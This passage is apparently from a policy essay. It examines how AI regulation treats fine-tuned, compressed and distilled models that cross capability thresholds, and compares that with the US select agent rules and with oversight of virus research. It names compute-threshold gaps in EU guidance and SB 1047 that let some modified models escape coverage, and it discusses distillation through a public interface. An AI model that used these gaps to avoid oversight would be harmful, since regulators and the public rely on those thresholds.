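Customers and other outsiders make many fine-tuned versions that the original developer may never see. The European Commission regards an outsider as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its FAQ, the Commission expects this only in exceptional cases.

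If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, an outsider whose modification exceeds the one-third threshold takes on all the duties of that class, including notice. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general terms, and account for them in its own assessment.

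One third of the example model's compute is about 2.7×10^24 operations. If a partner with a copy of the full weights fine-tunes them with 2.4×10^24, the total is 1.04×10^25, which is above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. But the partner used less than one third of the original compute, and the original developer didn't do the extra training, so under the indicative test nobody is clearly responsible for the change that put the model over the threshold. The same gap exists for any modification between 2×10^24 and 2.7×10^24 operations. The Commission could close it by arguing that the change was significant whatever its size.

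If an outsider can't know or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The developer of the example model believes its model is outside the class. If it also keeps its compute secret, a customer could become a provider after only 3.3×10^22 operations, one-eightieth of the limit that would apply if the developer had published the figure.

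A third of the original compute is a very high threshold for detecting danger. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% in general performance once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They proposed counting fine-tuning above 15%, which would be 1.2×10^24 operations for the example model. Even 15% is far too high for detecting gains in a narrow skill. DLA Piper has seen organisations materially change a public model's abilities with a fairly small data set and far less than a third of the compute. A threshold set at any fixed fraction of the original compute will not reliably detect fine-tuning on a single dangerous subject.

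SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, drew its line in almost the same place but tried to cover versions on both sides of it. The bill applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Below that, the bill had a category called "covered model derivative". According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it included:

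- unmodified copies
- copies changed after training in ways other than fine-tuning
- copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- copies combined with other software

The cost condition on fine-tuned copies seems to have left a large gap. A copy that a customer spent $50,000 fine-tuning would have been neither a new covered model nor, on the literal wording, a derivative. A better clause would have covered every fine-tuned copy and used cost only to decide who was responsible for it.

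Where the fine-tuning takes place also matters. Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service and never receive the weights. In such cases, the European Commission thinks control over the weights may matter in deciding who modified the model. This is sensible because a developer that runs its customers' versions on its own servers can restrict all of them on the day it discovers that the model has crossed a threshold.

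### Compressed copies

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation. This makes the model cheaper to run, and usually aims to preserve as much of its ability as possible. The smaller file is also easier to steal. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes in full and 1.4 terabytes after compression.

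It is hard to measure exactly how much ability a compressed copy keeps. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service and as compressed weights on another company's servers, and the results differed materially. But the compressed version also ran without extended reasoning or the provider's filter, so the audit can't show how much of the difference came from compression.

The law is clearer on compressed copies. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses, so a compressed copy's total is at least as high as the original's. An outsider who only compresses a model uses almost no training compute and normally doesn't become its provider. SB 1047 would have treated such a copy as a derivative. A developer should protect compressed copies at least as well as the original unless a test shows that the dangerous ability is gone.

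### Distillation by the developer

A distilled model has its own weights, so it is not a copy of its teacher, and it may be much smaller. In early 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and similar kinds of reuse could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. On that estimate, a student trained with 1.2×10^24 operations could perform as well as a model trained from scratch with 1.2×10^25. They recommended that regulators allow for this reduction when applying a compute threshold.

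The annex to the Commission's guidelines expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher model from a distilled model's total. DLA Piper advises that the total must include it, which is correct for compressed copies but not for distilled models.

Still, a developer's duties for a model can extend to a version distilled from it, even if the original model's training compute is not counted towards the distilled version. The Commission defines "model" broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model, the Commission can therefore treat the distilled version as part of the same model.

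New York briefly had a more direct rule. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models made by distilling a frontier model, then defined as one that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. A developer could not have escaped the law by selling only the smaller, distilled model. The amendment of March 2026 removed this coverage. A bill in Arizona proposed the same approach. California's SB 53 doesn't address distillation, and SB 1047 would probably have missed distilled models too, because its list of derivatives was limited to copies.

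New York's clause was a sound idea, but its coverage depended on how much compute was used to train the teacher model. If a teacher trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability, the clause would not have covered the teacher or the student.

### Distillation by outsiders

An outsider can distil a model through its public interface without having the weights, and the original developer has no control over the result.

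In 2026 the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Moonshot would have had little time to do this. It was promoting K3 in Shanghai by 17 July, and Anthropic had by then offered Fable 5 to the public for less than three weeks in total.

Government tests of K3 offer some evidence about what distillation might pass on. The British and American AI institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps,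 and the most capable American models completed 28.5. NIST found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its lower scores were not simply due to refusals.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain this pattern. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so a student model that learned from Claude's answers would be trained on few examples of that skill. It could match the teacher on ordinary tests and still be much worse at hacking. This is plausible, but the pattern would look the same if Moonshot had trained K3 independently and paid little attention to hacking.

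If the explanation is right, a filter limits what outsiders can copy as well as what users can do. But the protection may be temporary. Three months after the official assessment, Moonshot had a version of K3 with far stronger hacking skills.

No American or European rule described here makes the original developer responsible for a student that an outsider trained without its help. Under the AI Act, the outsider is the provider of its own model, and the teacher's training compute doesn't count toward the student's total. Only a test of the student's abilities is likely to reveal that it is unexpectedly capable. It would be unfair to hold the original developer liable for every such model, but the law could require it to look for suspicious bulk use of its interface. If the developer then discovered that the teacher had crossed a threshold, it could tell the authorities which accounts had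 collected large numbers of answers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and interface on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

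It did this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the full data and 33.3% for K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain over K3. Most of the new skill probably came from general improvements in coding and independent work, as Anthropic had concluded about Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that discovers its model has crossed a threshold can't assume that removing the obvious training data will bring the model back below it.

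Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, and by its own figures it succeeded. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. The released K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, while the uncut version would have scored higher. Comparing a model with those already public is a reasonable way to judge the added danger of one release, but a poor way to set a permanent limit. If every company may publish a model as capable as the best public one, a single careless release raises the limit for everyone.

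TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by 5 November. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it. Those who have downloaded it can also fine-tune it, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model from everyone during the roughly twelve days between the two releases.

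A law could use that interval by requiring a developer to offer a powerful model only on its own servers for, say, 30 days before publishing the weights, and to give official testers the weights at the start. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. Early access would let testers check such figures while the developer could still withdraw the model. Ordinary users would lose little, because they could already use the model through the developer's service.

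After a model's weights are published, an authority can still ask the hosting site to remove them and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would have some effect on K3.1 Pro, because even its compressed weights are far too large for an ordinary home computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that controls outside the model can keep working after fine-tuning removes the model's own safeguards. These measures would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines, and they would do much less about a small distilled model that runs on a laptop.

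In the European Union, uploading weights for public download counts as placing a model on the market. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so Moonshot doesn't qualify for them when it publishes the weights of such a model.

### Tracing descent or testing each model

A rule based on descent can take effect on the day of the discovery, because the developer can look up every version it has made from the model and restrict them all. Testing each version takes longer. If the developer has 20 versions and one team needs three days for each, the last result arrives after 60 days, and someone may have stolen or misused that version by then.

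Descent from a dangerous model is also only a rough indicator of danger. A student model trained only to answer questions about refunds may be unable to provide useful information about weapons, and requiring a year of expensive security for it would be wasteful. Descent can also be difficult to prove. A company that secretly distilled a rival's model has a strong incentive to deny it, and a model that combines weights from several sources may have no obvious parent.

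Developers can rely too heavily on a model's origins as evidence that it is safe. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, refers to "safely derived models" in the European code of practice, a concept that spares providers of systemic-risk models some duties. Such an exemption depends on the original model being safe. If the developer later finds that it is not, every exemption that relied on that model should end at once.

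Testing each model afresh addresses the danger directly, regardless of who made the model or how. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 moved partly in this direction. It would have covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the legislature later dropped this language. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether the law should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of its cost or compute.

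There are serious practical objections. Agarwal concludes from the Kimi K3 audit that a single score is too unstable for policy, because results depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. The German submission says that benchmarks quickly become too easy and lack common standards. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that a test with many qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them and would discourage innovation, although they also criticise compute thresholds. The July assessment of Kimi K3 was also no guide to K3.1 Pro in October.

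Neither method fully accounts for what users can add to a model's abilities with tools, repeated attempts and more computing power. Ansari finds the same gap in any rule that regulates only the trained model. Testers should therefore give a descendant model the same tools that revealed the ability in the original.

The law could use a model's descent to decide whether it needs immediate attention, and test results to decide whether it can return to normal legal treatment. After a model crossed a capability threshold, the developer would have temporary duties for every version it had made until that version passed a test, and it would have to test publicly available versions first. It would also have to warn anyone who had received the weights. Those recipients would then have a fixed time to test their own versions. Models distilled by outsiders would need separate testing, because the original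 developer might not know that they exist.

### The example model's April release

Suppose distilling the example model took 1.2×10^24 operations, including those used to generate examples with the full model. The table shows how each rule would apply to the version released on 15 April.

| Rule | Does it cover the distilled version? |
|---|---|
| EU: developer's versions count as one model | Probably, if the full model has high-impact capabilities |
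| EU: presumption above 10^25 operations | No; the total is 9.2×10^24 even with the full model's training |
| Tenfold adjustment proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | Yes; it would count as 1.2×10^25 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | No |
| SB 1047 and New York's original distillation clause | No; the full model used less than 10^26 |

The better reading of the European guidelines is that the distilled version is part of the full model, because the developer made it from that model and the Commission had distillation in mind when it adopted its broad definition. If the full model is in the systemic-risk class, the developer must therefore assess and reduce the risks of the April release as well. The developer's best reply is that the distilled version began as a new network with its own large training run, so it started its own lifecycle. That argument would be stronger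 if most of the training had used ordinary data instead of the full model's answers.

Under either reading, the developer should test the distilled version in the first days of May, before it tests any checkpoint still in storage. If it runs the distilled version on its own servers, it can restrict access during testing. If it published the weights, it can stop downloads from its own page, warn the people it knows have copies and ask other sites to remove theirs.

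The choice of reading also affects outsiders who fine-tune a published version. If the distilled version is a separate model, an outsider becomes the provider of the modified model after using 4×10^23 operations, a third of the student's own compute. If it is part of the full model, the threshold is at least 2.7×10^24 operations. Someone who used 10^24 operations for fine-tuning would therefore be responsible for the result only if the distilled version is a separate model.

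## The select agent rules for dangerous pathogens

American law already covers laboratories that discover they hold something far more dangerous than they expected. The rules on "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, set deadlines for reporting the discovery, securing the material and disposing of it. They also cover laboratories whose material was unregulated until the government added it to the select agent list. A developer whose model unexpectedly crosses a capability threshold is in a similar position, although copies of the model's weights are harder to count than vials, and testing for its abilities is harder than identifying a species.

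### Registration and the exemption for diagnostic laboratories

The rules are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, according to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the Code. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service. Each certificate covers particular agents and activities at one location and lasts at most three years. Anyone who will have access to the agents needs government approval after a security check by the Attorney General. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who must be physically present and ensure that the laboratory follows the rules.

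Thirteen of the listed agents, including those that cause smallpox, plague and anthrax, belong to a stricter class called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds one needs at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive.

A hospital laboratory can't register in advance for every disease its patients might have, so the U.S. Code exempts diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a specimen. To qualify, the laboratory must report the agent and then transfer or destroy it by the deadlines set in the regulations.

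| Duty after identifying the agent | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Secure it against theft, loss or release | From identification until transfer or destruction |
| Report the most dangerous agents by telephone, fax or email | Immediately |
| Send a written report, for any agent | 7 calendar days |
| Transfer it to a registered laboratory or destroy it | 7 calendar days; 30 for botulinum neurotoxins and certain staphylococcal toxins |

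The laboratory must also tell whoever sent the specimen. It has seven days after an infected patient's care ends to transfer or destroy the specimens collected from that patient. If the specimen came from a proficiency test, the laboratory has 90 days from receipt to report and dispose of it. CDC or APHIS must authorise a transfer in advance, and the recipient must confirm within two business days that the agent has arrived.

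An unregistered laboratory may not keep the agent after the deadline. According to an archived APHIS/CDC guidance page, keeping a positive specimen without registration violates federal law, even as a reference for later tests.

The exemption protects a laboratory that had a select agent without knowing it. The deadlines in the table start when the laboratory identifies the agent, and it does not have to show that it could not have done so sooner. This is lenient, but a diagnostic laboratory has little reason to delay a result, because identifying the disease is its job. An AI developer may benefit from delay, so the same rule would work less well for capability tests unless the law also specified when developers must run them.

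The regulations list the agents that require an immediate report separately from the Tier 1 agents, and the two lists can diverge. HHS, the health department that includes CDC, admitted that it forgot to add one Tier 1 bacterium to the immediate-report list when it began regulating the bacterium in 2016. Nipah virus became a Tier 1 agent in January 2025, but the regulations still did not list it for immediate reporting in August 2026. An AI law could avoid this mismatch by tying the reporting deadline directly to the capability threshold.

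### Fragments, modified strains and weakened strains

The rules cover some genetic material as well as whole organisms. A laboratory needs registration for genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* says that this currently means only the genomes of positive-strand RNA viruses. Cells can read the genetic material of these viruses directly. The rules also cover genes for a listed toxin if the genes can be used to make its toxic form.

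A listed agent remains on the list after genetic modification, and the government does not have to prove that the modified version is dangerous. A laboratory that believes its strain is too weak to pose a severe threat can apply for an exclusion by submitting scientific evidence. The exclusion takes effect only when the government notifies the laboratory that it has approved the application, and it no longer applies if someone restores the strain's virulence.

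CDC (2024) applied this reasoning to a vaccine strain of Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The strain had been exempt because it was weakened, but CDC found that versions without either of two key mutations were more dangerous and decided that those versions were select agents.

The same approach would suit models made from a dangerous one, which would stay under the original's security requirements until they passed a test. But an exclusion would be less reliable for a model than for a virus. A laboratory can sequence a weakened strain to check that the important mutations are still there, whereas a developer has no comparable way to confirm that a model can't recover an ability through fine-tuning. An exclusion might therefore apply only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, and end if it publishes the weights.

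### The smallpox vials of 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two centres, one at CDC and one in Russia, keep the virus. On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found more of it in a cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland. While preparing for a laboratory move, the scientist looked inside 12 cardboard boxes that had no known owner. They held 327 vials with labels dating from about 1946 to 1964, including six labelled as smallpox virus (FDA, 2016).

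| Time on 1 July 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:30 p.m. | The scientist finds a vial labelled "Variola", the smallpox virus |
| 1:00 p.m. | The scientist tells a division director, and they look through more boxes |
| 1:30 p.m. | They leave the boxes in the cold room; the director's supervisor is out, so the director sends an email |
| 5:00 p.m. | They tell the supervisor |
| 5:30 p.m. | The supervisor contacts NIH's Responsible Official |
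| 5:50 p.m. | The supervisor delivers the boxes by hand, and the official puts them in a registered high-containment laboratory |
| 6:28 p.m. | The official speaks to the FBI after three failed attempts |
| 6:35 p.m. | The official tells CDC |

CDC heard about the smallpox vials six hours after they were discovered. The boxes spent about five of those hours in a refrigerator that Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* describes as unsecured. Once the right official knew, it took about 20 minutes to secure them. Most of the delay came from staff reporting to their managers instead of calling that official directly.

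Nobody entered the secure laboratory again until 7 July, when CDC and the FBI began a joint investigation. CDC took 16 vials that day, including the six labelled as smallpox, and destroyed them in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. Government laboratories destroyed 195 of the other 311 vials and kept 116 for research. The investigators accounted for every vial in the boxes but could not determine who had made them or how they had come to be there.

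The diagnostic exemption did not apply, because nobody had sent the vials in for diagnosis. On a strict reading, the FDA had been holding smallpox illegally since the select agent programme began in 2003. It had not fully inventoried its laboratories then or in 1980. The FDA's review also found that departing scientists had left material behind and that no single person was responsible for the shared cold room. Staff had moved the vials without following the packaging guidelines. The agency responded with a full inventory, a checklist for departing scientists, a named person in charge of each storage unit, and plans for unannounced audits.

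Organisations fairly often discover select agents they are not registered to hold. CDC counted at least 100 reports of such discoveries since 2003 in its proposed rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). Many involved material from the projects of staff who had left, and some labels used obsolete names. CDC proposed an explicit duty to report any such discovery immediately, but in December CDC (2024) finalised only the changes to the list of agents and left the other proposals for a separate rule. As of August 2026, the regulations still did not contain the duty.

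Reporting an old vial also means admitting to unregistered possession, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties, so a scientist who finds one might be tempted to destroy it quietly. An AI developer that finds a forgotten checkpoint of a dangerous model would face the same temptation, and deleting a file is easier than sterilising a vial. A law could reduce the temptation by exempting developers from penalties for the period before the discovery if they report it promptly and preserve their access logs.

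### The chimeric viruses of 2021

On 17 November 2021, CDC added to the select agent list versions of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, that someone has deliberately altered by adding genes that contribute to the virulence of the earlier SARS virus. These are called chimeric viruses because they combine genetic material from different viruses. CDC feared that such a virus could spread like SARS-CoV-2 and be as deadly as the earlier SARS virus.

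CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) put the rule into effect on the day of publication and invited comments afterwards. The agency said it acted at once partly because it could not predict how infectious or virulent the hybrids would be. Anyone who wanted to create one had to get approval beforehand, and laboratories that already had one were given a short period to comply.

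The CDC had imposed duties on existing stocks before. The 2012 Federal Register rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* added the original SARS virus and two other viruses to the select agent list after a public comment period, and it allowed more time to comply.

| Duty of a laboratory that already held the virus | 2012 listing | 2021 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | 60 days (4 December 2012) | 30 days (17 December 2021) |
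| Comply fully, if already registered for other agents | 60 days (4 December 2012) | 90 days (15 February 2022) |
| Register and comply fully, if not registered | 180 days (3 April 2013) | 90 days (15 February 2022) |

Full compliance in 2021 meant obtaining a new or amended certificate and meeting all the requirements on security, training, inventories and emergency plans. The agency expected the total cost to be very low because it knew of only one registered laboratory interested in making the hybrids. It estimated that a laboratory that only had to amend its registration would spend $67 on paperwork. A medium-sized research institute starting from nothing would spend about $79,000, with a range from $41,000 to $937,000.

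CDC also said that the rule would have no retroactive effect. A laboratory that had made a hybrid in October 2021 had not broken the rule, but it could not keep the virus after 15 February without registering. An AI law could usefully make the same distinction, requiring better security for an existing model without treating its training as an offence. Unlike a funding pause, a law also applies to research without government funding.

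The 2021 timetable was weak because it required notice before it imposed any specific new security duty. An unregistered laboratory could report its hybrid on day 30 and wait until day 90 to meet the full security standard. The diagnostic rules are better in this respect because they require laboratories to secure the agent as soon as they identify it.

### Which duties would work for weights

Identifying a select agent is easier than identifying a dangerous model. The government has already decided that the plague bacterium is dangerous, so a laboratory only has to determine whether its specimen contains it, using an established assay that another laboratory can repeat. A developer running a capability test has to determine whether the model is dangerous in the first place, and the result is often inconclusive. An AI law could narrow this difference by specifying in advance a test and the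 score that triggers a report. Developers would then know when they had to report, even if experts still disagreed about what the score meant.

Copies of weights are also harder to count than vials, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. Pathogens can be hard to count too, since a thief could take a small sample and grow more, and the FDA failed to count its vials for decades. Exact copies of weights are easier to search for, because a developer can compute a file's digital fingerprint and automatically check its computers for matches. A compressed or fine-tuned version would have a different fingerprint, so the developer would still need a register of everything it had made.

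The biggest difference is in disposal. A diagnostic laboratory that sterilises a specimen usually loses nothing of commercial value, but a developer that deletes its last copy of a model's weights loses the whole training run, perhaps because of a false alarm. The equivalent duty for developers should be to move one copy of the weights to approved storage and delete the others within a fixed time. Congress would have to create a system for approving such storage, since no equivalent of a registered laboratory exists for models.

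Several other duties would transfer to AI with little change. The developer could telephone the authority on the day of the result and send a fuller report within a week. It could also name one person whom staff must call directly, which would have saved several hours in 2014. Under the eCFR's text, a registered laboratory must audit its long-term stocks whenever it moves them, a lead scientist joins or leaves, or someone finds that an agent is missing. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers, whose researchers also change jobs and leave old files behind.

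The select agent rules improve on American AI law most clearly in their treatment of theft. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately on discovering it, even if it later recovers the agent, and must estimate when the theft happened. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. In 2024, CDC proposed defining "loss" as an inability to account for an agent known to be in the laboratory's possession. This definition would also suit weights, because it would cover a missing backup drive even if nobody could show that it was stolen.

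Government security checks on staff would address insider theft, which Anthropic's 2025 security standard partly excluded. But these checks take time, so they should have a longer deadline. On the first day, the developer can limit access to a small group it already trusts.

### The burden on research

Scientists have objected to the cost of these rules from the start. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the original version would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Science advocates also worried about the government's broad power to restrict experiments.

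Later complaints concern research that could protect people. When CDC considered adding four hantaviruses, which people can catch from rodents, to the list, opponents warned that the new requirements would crowd existing laboratories and delay work on vaccines and treatments. CDC decided against it, mainly because the viruses rarely spread between people and are hard to grow. More than 320 comments supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. Many commenters said the rules were holding back better vaccines for animals. Four comments opposed removal, partly because laboratory workers often catch *Brucella* and hospitals might stop reporting exposures.

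The government largely accepted the complaint about *Brucella*. APHIS (2024) said that removing the bacteria from the select agent list would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics. It considered the rules effective at protecting the public but conceded that they "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures.

The removal was slow, however. CDC must review its list at least every two years, but it asked for comments on *Brucella* in March 2020 and the change took effect in January 2025. By contrast, it had added the chimeric viruses in a day. Adding agents quickly and removing them slowly may be tolerable for bacteria, whose dangers change little from year to year, but it would be a serious defect in a law on AI, because a model that is exceptional in May could have publicly available rivals by December. Strict duties triggered by a test result should expire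 after a few months unless the authority renews them.

Security rules can also obstruct the people working on defences. Just as vaccine researchers need access to the pathogen, AI researchers need access to a dangerous model to build filters and find out whether models derived from it share the ability. The authority could approve a few outside teams in advance so they would not have to wait for registration after a surprising result.

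### The example model

Suppose a law applied the diagnostic laboratory's deadlines to the example model and treated its dangerous ability like an agent that requires an immediate report. Suppose also that a developer who wanted to keep the model had 90 days to register, as laboratories did in 2021.

| Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Telephone the authority and secure all three storage sites |
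| 8 May | Send the written report, move one copy to approved storage and delete the others |
| 30 July | Register and meet the full security standard, or delete the remaining copy |

If the law dated identification from the confirmed finding on 20 May, the second deadline would move to 27 May, and the weights could stay under ordinary security until 20 May. The first-day duties should therefore start from the failed test, but the last copy should be deleted only after confirmation.

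The law would have to extend the exemption to developers expressly, because a diagnostic laboratory receives a specimen from someone else and normally gives it up, whereas this developer made the model and wants to keep it. Without an exemption, the general ban on unregistered possession would make storing the weights unlawful from 1 March at the latest, two months before the developer knew what the model could do.

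The distilled version would count as a modified strain, so the developer would have to secure it too until the authority accepted evidence that it was harmless. A laboratory must notify the government immediately when it discovers that an agent has escaped containment, and by analogy the developer would report the April release in its telephone call on 1 May. If the developer had published the distilled version's weights, it could not meet the 8 May deadline for copies other people had downloaded.

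## Virus experiments with unexpectedly dangerous results

The select agent rules work best when a laboratory finds something already on the government's list. But scientists can make a virus more dangerous than they intended, and that virus may not be on any list. Since 2001 governments have responded to such experiments by trying to restrict publication, pausing funding and reviewing proposals. The closest parallel to a rule for unexpectedly crossing a threshold is a condition in one American research grant, which required the recipient to stop work and report if a virus grew more than ten times better than its parent. The parties later spent years arguing over whether this had happened.

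### Mousepox in 2001

Australian scientists wanted to control mouse plagues with a contagious virus that would make mice infertile. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many vaccinated mice. The team published the result in 2001, and biosecurity experts worried that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way.

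A reviewer who asked only about the project's purpose would have found little to object to. Later that year, the virologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that earlier research had made the result predictable. If they were right, a rule based on what a competent scientist should have foreseen would have covered the experiment, but one based on the team's own forecast would not.

### The ferret studies and the Dutch export licence

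In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. The result was less surprising than the mousepox one because the teams had set out to learn whether this was possible, but nobody had decided beforehand what should happen if it was.

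In December 2011 the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity advisory board, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about how the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains in nature. Officials had also found no workable way to send the details only to scientists who needed them, and the journals published both papers in full.

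Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work in January 2012, at first for 60 days. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted until January 2013, the month before the US government published new rules.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence. European export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier argued that the paper qualified. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether publishing a paper can be an export. Officials had used export law because it was available and left its scope unclear, as with the American order against Anthropic's models in 2026.

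These measures also came late. By the time officials were arguing about whether the papers should be published, the viruses were already stored in laboratory freezers and Fouchier had described the results at a conference.

### The 2014 funding pause and the 2017 review system

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Routine testing of natural strains could generally continue, and agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH eventually let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

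HHS ended the pause in December 2017 by adopting a review system for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". NIH staff would refer a proposal for departmental review if they reasonably anticipated that it would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. NIH defended continued funding by arguing that failing to prepare for the next pandemic was also very risky. Its infectious disease institute, NIAID, told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which proposals needed a closer look.

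The pause and the review system both depended on the expected result. This makes sense for funding decisions, since an agency has to make them before the experiment. But if everyone expects a harmless result, the proposal isn't reviewed and nobody plans for a dangerous one. An AI law that applied only to models forecast to cross a capability threshold would have the same weakness.

### The tenfold rule in EcoHealth Alliance's grant

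In one case NIAID did plan for the possibility that its forecast was wrong. In 2014 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people, received an NIH grant to research bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work as a subcontractor. In May 2016 NIAID asked whether the funding pause covered the planned experiments.

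EcoHealth replied that its hybrid coronaviruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to immediately stop experiments with any that grew much better than expected, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

NIAID agreed that the work was outside the pause and made a version of the offer binding. It set the limit at "1 log", which is a factor of ten. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) traces how the condition then changed:

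| Date | Result that triggers the duty | What EcoHealth must do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | A hybrid virus grows more than ten times better than its parent strain | Stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | None; NIH left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated in that year's award |
| June 2018 | A virus grows more than ten times better than wild strains | Notify two NIAID officials immediately; further work may need review |
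| July 2019 | None; NIAID judged that the renewed project did not need the condition | Nothing stated |

The 2016 version was the best of these. NIAID accepted a reassuring forecast, but it also specified a measurement that would show if the forecast was wrong and what EcoHealth had to do in that case. By 2018 EcoHealth no longer had to stop automatically, and the comparison had also changed. In June 2020 NIAID included a duty to stop work in a different EcoHealth grant.

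### A late report and a disputed result

During the grant's fifth year, from June 2018 to May 2019, the Wuhan laboratory tested hybrid viruses in mice. One of them unexpectedly made the mice sicker than a natural virus did, according to a letter NIH later sent to Congress (The Intercept, 2023). NIH and prominent scientists have said that these viruses were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused COVID-19.

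EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019. NIH should have asked about it within 30 days of the deadline but did not until 23 July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report on 3 August, more than two years after the research year had ended. NIH then concluded that one experiment had probably exceeded the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have notified the agency immediately.

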